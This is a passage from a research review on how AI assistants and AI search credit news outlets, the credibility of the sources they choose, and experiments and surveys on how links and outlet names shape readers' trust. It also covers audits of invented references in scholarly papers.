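| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 69% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72% | 66% | 16% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 59% | 45% | 7% |
| GPT-5 mini (ChatGPT) | 54% | 29% | 1% |

"Distinctive reporting" means events or findings particular to the article, as judged by another language model. Most answers paraphrased part of the article, and under 2% reproduced passages word for word. The first column shows how often a reader could get the gist without opening the article. It doesn't prove that the model used the article, because the model could have found the same facts in another outlet's story.

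The figures in the last column are, if anything, too high, because they include cases where the outlet's name appeared only in data returned alongside the answer. Gemini's text named a Canadian source of any kind in 2% of answers. ChatGPT's text did so in 54%, but it almost never named the outlet whose article Bridgman and Owen were testing.

When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, the answers named it in 74% (Grok) to 97% (Claude) of cases. Bridgman and Owen conclude that leaving names out is a design choice, not a technical limit. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a model can easily repeat a name given in the question, while working out which of several newsrooms broke a story is much harder. The share of answers linking to a Canadian news site rose from 45% with the basic question to 91% with this one for Grok, and from 29% to 59% for ChatGPT, but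 hardly changed for Gemini and Claude.

### How a newsroom's name gets lost

One of the articles was a Toronto Star report about a cancelled condo project at Cloverdale Mall. When Bridgman and Owen asked the consumer version of Claude about it, the answer included facts from the Star's reporting but credited them to Toronto Life, a magazine that people can read for free. The cited page supported the claim, so an audit that checks only for that would pass the answer, even though the Star got no credit or traffic for its reporting.

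Paywalls do little to keep reporting out of assistants' answers. Answers covered distinctive reporting from paywalled outlets in 64% of cases and from free outlets in 70%, because other sites usually carry the same story. The models sometimes cited paywalled pages and reproduced long passages, but Bridgman and Owen could not tell whether the software had got past the paywall or found a stored copy. Translation can also hide a source. Bridgman and Owen found that one French-language article from La Presse Canadienne, a news agency, turned up only through English copies.

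Assistants can also retrieve a page without crediting it in the answer. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites a 2025 study that separates the pages an assistant visited from those it cited, and warns against treating the displayed links as a full record of what the assistant retrieved.

An answer can also credit a site it barely uses. Huang and colleagues compared the factual statements in AI Overviews with the pages cited. Pages from social media and forums such as Reddit supported a share of statements 22 percentage points below the average for cited sources. Page length could explain part of this gap, because the method favours long pages, which have more passages that might match a statement.

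### Which outlets get named

In the test without search, some answers named an outlet as the source of a claim, but far more suggested that the user check one, usually because the model had no answer.

| Outlet | Access | Named as a source | Recommended to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBC News | Free | 238 | 1,972 |
| The Globe and Mail | Paywall | 93 | 1,206 |
| CTV News | Free | 26 | 1,149 |
| Toronto Star | Paywall | 10 | 133 |
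| Montreal Gazette | Paywall | 1 | 3 |

Bridgman and Owen point out that the free national broadcasters did best and that regional papers were nearly absent. Free access probably helps, because crawlers can collect more training text from an open site and other sites can quote it more easily. But it can't explain why the Globe and Mail appeared about nine times as often as the Star. Fame probably matters more, because when a model has no answer and suggests somewhere to look, it tends to offer the names that occur most often in its training text.

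The test also put regional papers at a disadvantage, because all the stories came from national outlets' social media posts. Each column mostly reflects one company's models. Grok produced 95% of the cases in which an answer named an outlet as its source, and Claude produced 71% of the recommendations.

In Britain, one AI assistant makes little use of a free and famous broadcaster. In January 2026 the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, published an analysis of which outlets AI tools use for news. IPPR's *Revealed* reports that AI Overviews drew on the BBC for 52.5% of news queries and Perplexity for 36%, while ChatGPT drew on it less than on GB News or Marie Claire. The BBC has tried to block AI companies from using its material, and OpenAI told the newspaper City AM that it respects the choice of publishers such as BBC News. Perplexity kept citing the BBC even though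 the BBC had blocked its crawlers, as Tobitt (2026) points out in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*. ChatGPT's users therefore see little of the BBC because of the BBC's own decision, not because of the quality of its reporting.

Each of the four tools that IPPR examined also relied heavily on one news brand, which differed by product. On average, that brand received 34% of a tool's links to journalism. Gemini used the Guardian most often, in 53% of its answers. In Australia, an older study by Timothy Koskie of the University of Sydney examined 434 news summaries that Copilot wrote in 2024. Birmingham (2026), in *AI platforms favour global media over Australian outlets, Sydney Uni study finds*, reports that the summaries clearly favoured international outlets over Australian ones.

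Earlier audits, summarized in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), found that ordinary search engines also send most news readers to a small number of popular outlets. To find out what AI answers have changed, researchers therefore have to compare them with ordinary search results for the same queries.

### Compared with ordinary search results

Aral and colleagues made this comparison on the largest scale. They ran 11,372 English queries through Google from seven countries in 2024 and from 243 in 2025, about 2.8 million searches if each query is counted once per country per year. Where Google showed an AI Overview, they compared it with the ordinary results on the same page.

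They found that the Overviews were less varied. To measure variety, they turned each sentence or bullet point of an Overview, and each text snippet in the list of links, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The variety of a text is then the average, over all pairs of its parts a and b, of

1 − cos(a, b),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. Two parts that mean the same score close to 0, and unrelated parts score close to 1. The Overviews scored lower in every subject category. Because one writer's sentences resemble one another in style, Aral and colleagues used software to reword a sample of both kinds of text in the same way, and the gap grew. Still, sentences that together answer one question are bound to be closer in meaning than snippets from ten separate pages, some of them off the point. A reader of the Overview does meet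 a narrower text, but the score can't show whether a useful view is missing.

The Overviews also linked more often to the thousand most popular sites and less often to the rest. Aral and colleagues measured popularity using a list of the top million sites compiled by Cisco, a network company. The shift away from little-visited sites is less certain for the very smallest, because by the paper's count 23.3% of the sites in Overviews were missing from Cisco's list, compared with 21.2% of those in ordinary results. The two calculations may weight queries differently, but the figures suggest that mid-sized sites lost out more than obscure ones. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of generative search engines, likewise found that the engines cited a few sites repeatedly and a great many only once or twice. Hardly any news outlets were among the 25 most cited.

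Some Overviews had no links. Aral and colleagues found references in 92% of the AI answers to most queries but in 50% of the answers about Covid. The Covid figure comes from only 74 different queries, though the researchers ran them from many countries.

To see whether different systems use the same sites, Huang and colleagues compared the 100 domains that each system cited most often over 11,000 queries. They measured the overlap between each pair of lists by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of domains on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The similarity between AI Overviews and Google's ordinary results was 68%. GPT-4o-mini with web search had a similarity of 25% with the ordinary results and 24% with AI Overviews.

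If two lists of 100 domains share k of them, the overlap score is k / (200 − k), so 25% means they share 40 domains and 68% means they share 81. GPT-4o-mini still used a largely different set of sites from Google, but the difference is smaller than "25% overlap" suggests.

| Share of each system's citations | Ordinary Google results | AI Overviews | GPT-4o-mini with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media and forums | 13.4% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
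| Encyclopedias and reference works | about 10% | about 10% | 27.3% |
| News outlets | 1.7% | 2.4% | 7.2% |

Two systems can favour similar domains overall but answer any particular question from different pages. Huang and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues' audit of AI Overviews, which found that nearly 30% of the domains in the Overviews did not appear among the ordinary results for the same searches. *From Prompt to Recommendation* cites another 2026 audit that found little overlap between the sources of Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini. Huang and colleagues' queries also date from around 2018 and include few about current news, so the shares they report are weak evidence of which newspapers an assistant chooses for breaking news.

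### Whether the chosen sources are credible

Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews linked to fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones than ordinary results did. They used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which scores news sources on factual reporting and political leaning. Those ratings covered only 20.8% of the sites in ordinary results and 18.7% of those in Overviews, so the comparison leaves out about four sites in five. They also counted "medium" ratings as low, so an Overview that linked to a middling newspaper instead of a highly rated one would count as using a low-credibility source. By the same ratings, Overviews linked to fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones. Earlier research summarized in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* suggests that Google's ordinary results lean somewhat left, so this shift doesn't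 necessarily make the Overviews right-leaning.

Results for standalone assistants look more reassuring. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants on 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters. In the second half of 2025, the researchers' software put each claim to the assistants in six wordings, three written as if by a user who wanted to check the claim and three as if by one who believed it.

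| Assistant | Sources per answer | Credible sources | Low-credibility sources | Answers citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 6 | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 14 | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 20 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |

The last column shows why a low rate per source can mislead. Only about one in fifty of GPT-5's rated sources had low credibility, but it cited so many sources overall that 15% of its answers included a disinformation site. A longer list looks more thorough but gives a reader more chances to land on a bad page. On the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda.

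GPT-5 automatically spent longer reasoning in about 10% of conversations. In those, 85.8% of its sources were credible, compared with 69.8% in the rest. The questions that prompted longer reasoning may have had better sources available, so this does not show that reasoning improved its choice of sources. The user's wording seems to have mattered little. The share of low-credibility sources in GPT-4o's answers rose from 1.8% for the checker to 2.7% for the believer, a difference that could be due to chance, and it barely changed for the other assistants.

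The studies of source quality mostly disagree because they measured different things.

| Study | What it compared | How it judged sources |
|---|---|---|
| Aral and colleagues | AI Overviews with ordinary Google results | Published ratings for about a fifth of sites, with "medium" counted as low |
| Vykopal and colleagues | Four versions of assistants with one another | The same ratings, plus the authors' own categories: government, research and fact-checking sites as credible, social media as mixed |
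| Huang and colleagues | A small OpenAI model, AI Overviews and ordinary Google results | By type of site, with no rating of quality |

Vykopal and colleagues counted official and scientific pages as credible even if Media Bias/Fact Check had not rated them, which raises the share of credible sources. They also chose claims that fact-checkers had already written about, and fact-checking sites made up 16% to 35% of the citations. The assistants would have fewer good pages to find on a new rumour, and they did find fewer credible sources for local claims, which were the weakest or nearly the weakest topic for each assistant. Vykopal and colleagues did not run the claims through an ordinary search engine, so their figures can't confirm or refute the finding that AI Overviews use worse sources than Google's list of links. Huang and colleagues found that the OpenAI model avoided forums, but this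 doesn't necessarily make its sources better, because an encyclopedia article can be out of date and a forum post can come from an expert.

### The Tow Center's test of 2025

The best-known test of how assistants credit news appeared in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* in March 2025. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 publishers. They gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article and asked for its headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all.

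The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek credited the wrong source in 115 of 200 cases, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 answers linked to error pages. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free versions, but also more incorrect ones, because they declined fewer queries. Licensing deals and partnerships did not guarantee correct attribution. ChatGPT identified one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner has a deal with OpenAI. Perplexity Pro cited copies on other sites for three of ten Texas Tribune articles, although Perplexity had a partnership with the Tribune.

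Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results. Their test therefore shows that the tools failed at a task Google search could do. It doesn't show how often the tools would fail on typical questions, because few people paste in a paragraph and ask who published it. They also ran each query only once, and a repeat could have given a different answer.

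Nobody seems to have repeated this test in the same form with newer products. It followed up a November 2024 test in which, as Aral and colleagues recount, ChatGPT Search was confidently wrong in 146 of 200 attempts. In February 2025 ChatGPT was wrong in 134 of 200. The closest later studies, both run in February 2026, tested different things. Suzgun and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions about the day's BBC reporting, and most did well, but they could answer correctly without naming the outlet. Bridgman and Owen did measure naming, but their high rates came from questions that supplied the name. The 2025 error rates are out of date, and it is still unknown how well a 2026 assistant can trace a passage to its first publisher. In the Cloverdale Mall answer, a year later, the assistant still cited a copy instead of the original.

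### Trust needs a name

Someone who learned about Cloverdale Mall from Claude had no reason to think better of the Toronto Star, because Claude's answer didn't name it. If they liked the answer, they would have credited Claude or Toronto Life. If the Star had got the story wrong, they wouldn't have known to trust it less. When an assistant never names an outlet, the quality of the outlet's reporting doesn't affect how much these readers trust it.

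Without a source's name, readers also lose a way of judging the claim. They can't tell whether a report on a property developer came from a newspaper or from the developer's own press office, which has a stake in the story. A link gives the name to anyone who follows it, and about half of the Canadian answers linked to a Canadian news site, but the browsing records suggest that few people would open the link.

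Even when an assistant names its sources, readers may not be able to judge them. In September 2026 NewsGuard published an audit of seven chatbots' answers about American elections. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one site that looks like a local newspaper but has ties to a political network. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells labels for news sources, so it has an interest in showing that readers need them, but a reader who doesn't know a site can't tell from a local-sounding name that a political group is behind it.

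## An experiment with true and false links

Links may raise a reader's trust in an answer even when the reader cannot judge the sites they lead to. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this by showing people the same answers with and without links, some of them deliberately false. They preregistered the experiment, fixing their hypotheses, sample size and analysis before collecting data. Between 20 March and 2 April 2024, 4,927 American adults took part through the recruitment site Prolific. The sample roughly matched the population in gender and ethnicity but underrepresented older people, with 9% aged 65 or over compared with 22% of American adults.

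### Six versions of the same answers

In January 2024, Li and Aral typed nine queries into Google and saved the AI Overviews that appeared. Five queries were about policy disputes, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. The other four were about inflation, jobs replaced by AI, adult vaccines and the effects of climate change. Each participant read all nine answers in random order, one to a page.

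The wording of the answers was the same for everybody, but the researchers randomly put each person into one of six groups of about 800. One group saw the plain text and learned that AI had written it. Another saw it laid out like the extracts that Google copies from web pages, with a false statement that AI had not written it. The other four groups knew that they were reading AI text, and each saw one addition:

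- the clickable links that Google had supplied
- coloured highlighting that marked how well web pages backed a statement
- an explanation, adapted from Google's own, of how its AI search works and where it can fail
- a line saying what percentage of users had found the information helpful, which was a random number

For the links group, the researchers prepared altered versions of seven answers, replacing one link in each with a bad one. The bad link was broken in five of them and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Each person saw the altered versions of three of the seven answers, chosen at random, and the rest of the answers with all their original links.

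The other two answers, on inflation and vaccines, already had faults when Google generated them. The inflation answer recommended raising government spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation".

### How the experiment measured trust

After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and averaged the five into a trust score. The ratings were consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of consistency that runs from 0 to 1) above 0.87 for every query. The bias rating correlated least with the others, so the score reflects whether people believed an answer more than whether they found it fair. It measures trust in the text on the screen, not in Google or the linked sites.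 Li and Aral also asked whether participants would share the answer with an interested friend.

To compare the groups, Li and Aral fitted the model

Y = α + β + γX + η,

where Y is one person's score for one answer. X stands for the person's characteristics, such as age and education, and η allows for some queries drawing more trust than others. β is the difference between the person's group and the group that saw plain AI text. The table gives β for trust and for three other outcomes.

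| Compared with plain AI text | Trust (1 to 7) | Willingness to share (1 to 7) | Seconds per page | Clicks per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text presented as ordinary search | +0.04 | +0.14 | −2.5 | −0.57 |
| Links | +0.09 | +0.12 | +5.9 | +0.33 |
| Confidence highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 | −5.1 | −0.41 |
| Explanation of AI search | −0.01 | +0.01 | −1.3 | −0.44 |
| Other users' ratings | +0.02 | +0.02 | −1.7 | −0.43 |

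The effects on trust are small. The 0.09 increase for links is equivalent to one rating in eleven going up by a full point.

The model also treats the nine answers from one person as if they came from nine different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. As a stricter check, Li and Aral randomly reshuffled people among the groups in the data 500 times and counted how often chance alone produced a difference as large as the real one. For the effect of links on trust, this happened in 3% of the shuffles, so the effect is probably real. For the effect of the AI label on trust, it happened in 27%, so the experiment is only weak evidence for Li and Aral's finding that people trust text less when they think AI wrote it. There is better evidence that the label made people less willing to share the text, since chance produced a difference that large in only 2.4% of the shuffles.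 People may hesitate to send a friend AI text even when they believe it.

### One bad link

Answers with a bad link scored 0.02 lower on trust than answers with only good links, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Allowing for the margin of error, a bad link might have lowered trust by up to about 0.05, roughly half of what links added to it. The result held for broken links, but the estimate for irrelevant ones is based on only two answers and is too imprecise to be much use.

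Li and Aral conclude that links raise trust even when they are invalid or invented. Their design supports a narrower conclusion, because only one link in an answer was bad. The others led to real pages, so the experiment did not test whether links raise trust when all of them are false.

In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask ten questions of their own and rate GPT-4's answers from 1 to 10 (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025). The answers had no citations, one or five, shown as small numbers that revealed a web address when the reader pointed at them. Some people saw only false citations, with addresses taken from other participants' questions.

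Valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random ones by only about 0.13, which could be chance. Much of the gap between them may also be a chance difference between two groups of about a hundred people, because people rarely checked the citations. The citation numbers looked the same in both groups until someone pointed at one, which people did for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. If those answers accounted for the whole gap, the ones with random citations would have had to score nearly three points lower. They averaged 7.55, compared with about 8.1 for all answers with citations. People who had checked a random citation also didn't trust later answers less. Those who didn't look probably trusted random citations about as much as valid ones. People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

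### What highlighting did

Li and Aral report that highlighting lowered trust whether it showed high or low confidence, but their figures support this only for low confidence. They used orange for claims with conflicting evidence online and green for claims with valid references. Some pages had both colours and others had only orange, but none had only green.

Pages with only orange scored 0.34 lower on trust than pages with both orange and green. If the two kinds of page were about equally common, the average drop of 0.16 means that orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 and the two colours together hardly changed it. So the orange signs of doubt reduced trust, and green may have offset that effect.

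A drop in trust isn't necessarily a bad result, because the claims highlighted in orange were disputed. But people rated each answer as a whole, so we can't tell from the score whether they doubted only those claims or everything on the page. They spent five seconds less on highlighted pages, which doesn't suggest closer reading. Aral, Li and colleagues later recommended highlighting anyway, because earlier research had found it reduced over-reliance.

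The same arithmetic applies to the ratings from other users, whose average effect was close to zero because favourable and unfavourable percentages cancelled out. Favourable ratings (65% to 95%) raised trust by roughly 0.12, at least as much as links did, although the researchers' software had invented them.

### Clicking and time

People in the links group clicked more and spent about six seconds longer on each page, where the average stay was around 50 seconds. The extra clicks may not have been on the sources, because Li and Aral counted every click on the page, including those on the rating questions, and people made about eight clicks per page. The extra time came mainly in the first three pages and then shrank. People whose first answer had a bad link trusted it no less than people whose first answer had only good ones.

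Li and Aral also found that people who trusted AI answers more spent less time on them and clicked more. They suggest that trust makes readers less critical. However, these relationships were very weak. Each extra point of trust was associated with spending only about one second less on an answer, and trust accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in either time or clicks.

### Who responded most to links

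Links raised trust more among people without a college degree than among graduates, more among people who had never worked in technology, and more among Democrats than Republicans. Li and Aral regard these people as the most exposed to errors that come with links. Li and Aral also put people with little experience of AI in this group, but they found no significant difference by how often people used it.

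In each of the three comparisons, links raised trust most in the group that had trusted AI text less to begin with. This could be harmless if the answers were right. The explanation of how AI search works, which covered the technology's weaknesses as well as its strengths, had no effect on average, but it raised trust and willingness to share among people who had never used generative AI.

### What a paid survey leaves out

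Participants did not choose the questions and lost nothing if they believed a wrong answer. They received $2.40 for a task that took about 14 minutes on average, so they had a reason to hurry. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine might open more of the links.

Other features of the experiment may have made people more careful than usual. The researchers warned them at the start that some information might be fictitious and asked them to judge every answer, which few people do at home. All nine queries were about American public affairs, on which many people already had opinions. Li and Aral note that the results might differ for queries about shopping or household repairs.

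A single session also can't show what happens over months. A reader who keeps hitting dead links might come to distrust the assistant, or stop clicking. Only the search companies could run longer tests on their own products, and Li and Aral think the companies are unlikely to publish the results.

### Why an unopened link can raise trust

The simplest explanation is that readers take the presence of a citation as evidence. Ding and colleagues draw on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting people partly means not monitoring them. A link lets readers monitor the answer, which can reassure them even if they don't click it. On this view, a bad link reassures readers as much as a good one because they can tell the difference only by clicking.

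A footnote in a scholarly article is some evidence for a claim even to a reader who doesn't check it, because any other reader might expose an invented source. An assistant's answer usually has only one reader, so if that reader doesn't check the sources, nobody does.

When each query was analyzed separately, links significantly raised trust for only three of the nine: jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of the police, and inflation. The inflation answer gained trust even though it offered remedies for deflation and cited an article on that subject.

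### How often people check

The explanation holds only if most people ignore the links, and later studies suggest that they do. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates question nine assistants, including ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 and Perplexity, and judge the accuracy of the answers. The researchers did not mention references to the participants. Rates of pointing at references and of clicking on them stayed below 25% for every assistant. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, at about 22% for pointing and 12% for clicking.

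The students' satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even with Qwen, whose references scored lowest for accuracy (2.3 out of 4). Ouyang and Narechania see a "trust gap" here, but the students may have been right to be satisfied. The accuracy scores were for the cited pages, not the answers, and any of these assistants could probably explain from memory why leaves change colour. A study of twelve students is also too small to rank the products.

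*Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared several ways of displaying sources in a conversational assistant. With each, people opened the full text less than once per round. The table compares the available rates.

| Study | Who, and when | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 students told to judge accuracy, July 2025 | Pointing at a reference, or clicking on it | About 22% and 12% at most |
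| Ding and colleagues | 197 people who saw citations, March 2024 | Pointing at a citation to see its address | 10% of answers |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Americans searching Google as usual, March 2025 | Clicking a source inside an AI Overview | 1% of visits |

Pointing takes less effort than clicking, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, the lowest rate comes from the only study of people in their everyday activities.

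In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 42% of those who saw citations checked at least one during their ten questions. They gave lower ratings than those who checked none, probably because doubt prompts people to check, though what they found may have added to their doubt.

### Scanning for familiar names

CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) reports that in interviews with 20 people at Northwestern University, participants described looking through an answer's citations for outlets such as CNN or the New York Times, often without clicking the links. Some called this "a transitive property", meaning that because they trusted CNN, they could trust the answer.

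Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026), in *When the source is a bot*, saw something similar when they watched 30 adults use Google and Bing Chat (now Copilot) to work through everyday dilemmas about science in summer 2023. With the chatbot, participants tended to rely on whether they already knew the sites it cited instead of finding out who ran them. In a summary of the study, *Who says that's true?*, the researchers write that people often settled for "a familiar website name". Almost nobody asked the chatbot for evidence or asked why it had picked those sources.

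Many of these participants checked whether the chatbot had summarised its sources correctly, but they seldom checked whether independent sources agreed. They were on a recorded video call with a researcher, so they may have checked more than they would have alone.

The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) interviewed 53 regular chatbot users in India and the United States in October 2025, asking them to share their screens and think aloud. *Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants liked being able to tailor information to their interests and described chatbots as a supplement to news reporting. The researchers don't estimate how common any behaviour was because the sample is too small. The Northwestern study has the same limit, so neither shows what share of readers scan for names.

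Looking for a known name is a better habit than counting links, because an outlet's record is useful information. How much a name adds to belief depends on what the reader thinks of the outlet. But a name on the screen does not show that the page exists or that it supports the answer. Scanning for names could also help explain why one broken link did so little damage in Li and Aral's experiment, because a reader who looks only at names won't discover that a link is dead.

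### References that nobody can have read

Researchers who ask an assistant for references are in the same position as other readers, except that they then publish the references under their own names. Usually nobody can tell whether an author has read a cited paper, but if the reference is invented, the author can't have read it.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the largest count in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, collecting 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dating from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three servers where researchers post work before peer review (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Their software looked up each title in two large databases of scholarly work and found 95.1% of them. It then removed web pages and other non-academic items, corrected misread titles and searched again, which left 1.54%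 unmatched. A final search on Google Scholar reduced that share further.

Some real papers fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so Zhao and colleagues did not count every unmatched reference as invented. The unmatched share had been fairly steady until late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and they counted only the rise above that level. By August 2025, their estimates were as follows.

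| Collection | Invented references, as a share of all references | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| SSRN (social science and law) | 1.91% | 50 |
| arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 260 |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals) | 0.27% | 370 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 480 |

If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. The method assumes that nothing else raised the share of unmatched references after 2022. The increase was larger in fields and papers whose wording showed more signs of AI writing, which supports that assumption but doesn't prove it for any single paper. Many papers contained one or two invented references, and few had mostly invented ones. This is consistent with authors accepting a list from an assistant without checking each entry.

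A second count gives a far lower figure. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports an audit that Maxim Topaz and colleagues published in The Lancet in May. They checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 invented ones, about one in 24,000. The share of papers with an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

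Even at the end of 2025, the Lancet rate was about 0.013% of references, a twentieth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for the same archive that August. Much of the gap probably comes from the Lancet team's method, which looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record with the title given. Invented papers often have no identifier, and Practical Neurology notes that the audit left out references without one. The team estimated that 91% of the references it flagged were invented, but did not estimate how many it had missed. Its figure is best read as a minimum, and the one from Zhao and colleagues as an estimate of the total. Topaz and colleagues also point out that some invented references may come from paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, rather than from careless use of AI.

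*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a smaller count, checked 464 suspicious references in computing education research by hand and confirmed that 30 of them, in 14 papers, were invented. At the field's SIGCSE conference, the number of invented references rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

Invented references are probably only a small part of the references that authors copy without reading the source. In experiments from 2023 to 2025 that Zhao and colleagues cite, between 20% and 91% of the references that language models produced were invented. At the lowest rate, each invented reference would have come with about four real ones that the author also hadn't checked, so unchecked references would make up about 1.4% of the total in PubMed Central and nearly 10% in SSRN. If newer assistants invent fewer references, the true shares are higher, because each invented reference would come with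 more unchecked real ones. Both audits would miss a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't support.

Reviewers and editors seldom catch invented references. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv papers with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of those references remained. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers in the Lancet audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in it. Some invented papers now have Google Scholar entries because other papers cite them, so a careful reader who looks one up may conclude that it exists.

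## What happens to a news outlet's reputation when an assistant cites it

In the interviews at Northwestern University, some people said they trusted an AI answer because it cited CNN and they trusted CNN. If many readers think this way, an outlet's reputation affects how much people believe the answers that cite it, and wrong answers may damage that reputation. The polling company Ipsos has asked British adults about both effects, in a study of trust in answers for a publishers' trade body and a study for the BBC of whom people blame for wrong answers.

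### Trust in the outlet and trust in the answer

The trade body is the Association of Online Publishers (AOP), which released its study of AI in July 2026. Reeves (2026) writes for the AOP in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* that the trade body commissioned the study from DJB Strategies. The study combined traffic records from eight British publishing groups with an Ipsos survey of the public.

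Ipsos surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,000 people. When people completely trusted the source that an AI answer cited, more than 90% of them trusted the answer. The figure was around 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted the source, and around 10% when they completely distrusted it (Reeves, 2026, *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*).

Reeves calls the middle figure an "average trust", so it is not entirely clear whether these figures are shares of people or average scores. They are more likely shares, because people with no opinion of a source probably wouldn't give the answer an average of 25 out of 100. If so, the other 75% did not necessarily distrust the answer, and many of them may have had no opinion of it either.

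Reeves concludes that citing well-regarded publishers makes AI products seem more reliable. The survey can't show this, because it measured trust in the outlet and trust in the answer in the same people at the same time. Someone who is trusting by nature will tend to rate both highly, and people who pick the middle option for one question often pick it for the next. An answer that a reader already agrees with can also make its source look better. Reeves more cautiously describes "a strong correlation" in *AOP CRUNCH*, a review of an industry event where the study's author, David Buttle, presented the results.

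An outlet's name probably has some effect on how much people trust an answer, as the Northwestern interviews suggest. But Li and Aral, who added links to answers at random, found that the links raised trust by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. They didn't test famous names separately, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, swapping one outlet's name for another in the same answer should produce a gap far smaller than 80 percentage points.

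### Real answers or imagined ones

The AOP describes the Ipsos part of its study as behavioural testing, but the published results are what people said they would do. Its articles don't give the wording of the trust questions or indicate whether the answers came from live products or were mock-ups. The questions about clicking the links shown in each product give some idea of how far to rely on such statements. The table combines figures from *AOP CRUNCH* and Reeves (2026), *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*.

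| Product | Would click at least one link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Google results | 41% |
| Google's AI Mode | 37% |
| Google results with an AI Overview | 34% |
| ChatGPT | 26% |

The survey respondents said they clicked far more than the people in Chapekis and colleagues' browsing logs did. Those people opened an ordinary result in 15% of visits to pages without a summary and 8% of visits to pages with one. The respondents also seem to have underestimated how much a summary reduces their clicking. The drop from 41% to 34% in their answers is a reduction of about 18%, while Agarwal and Sen's experiment found a reduction of about 40%. The countries and measures differ, but if people misjudge their own clicking this much, when they could in principle remember it, their statements about trust deserve some caution too.

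The AOP has also published conflicting accounts of whether trust in an outlet brings it visitors. *AOP CRUNCH* reports that trust in the source doesn't make people more likely to click. In the article on trust, Reeves writes that it does, and his figures support him. Almost half of the people who trusted a source completely or somewhat said they would click at least one link, while hardly anyone who completely distrusted it said so.

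The disagreement probably comes from a separate measure, the share of people who would stop at the answer and do nothing more. This share was highest among people who completely distrusted the source (35%) and those who completely trusted it (32%). People who distrusted the source may have given up on the answer, while those who trusted it were satisfied. So a publisher does better to be trusted than distrusted, but complete trust may bring it fewer visits than partial trust. Buttle worries that this gives the most trusted outlets the weakest return.

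The outlet's name can also make a story the assistant misreports as believable as one it reports accurately. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) found serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers.

### When the answer is wrong

The BBC published its study with Ipsos in October 2025, on the same day as the results of the broadcasters' test. Ipsos surveyed 2,000 British adults, telling half of them about errors in AI answers, and held six workshops with 36 people. *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* (Ponsford, 2025) reports some of the results, and the table includes these and other results from the study.

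| Response to errors in AI answers about the news | Share |
|---|---|
| Would trust the original news source less | 42% |
| Quickly agreed that the news source should be held responsible | 35% |
| Said AI providers should ensure that answers are accurate | 36% |
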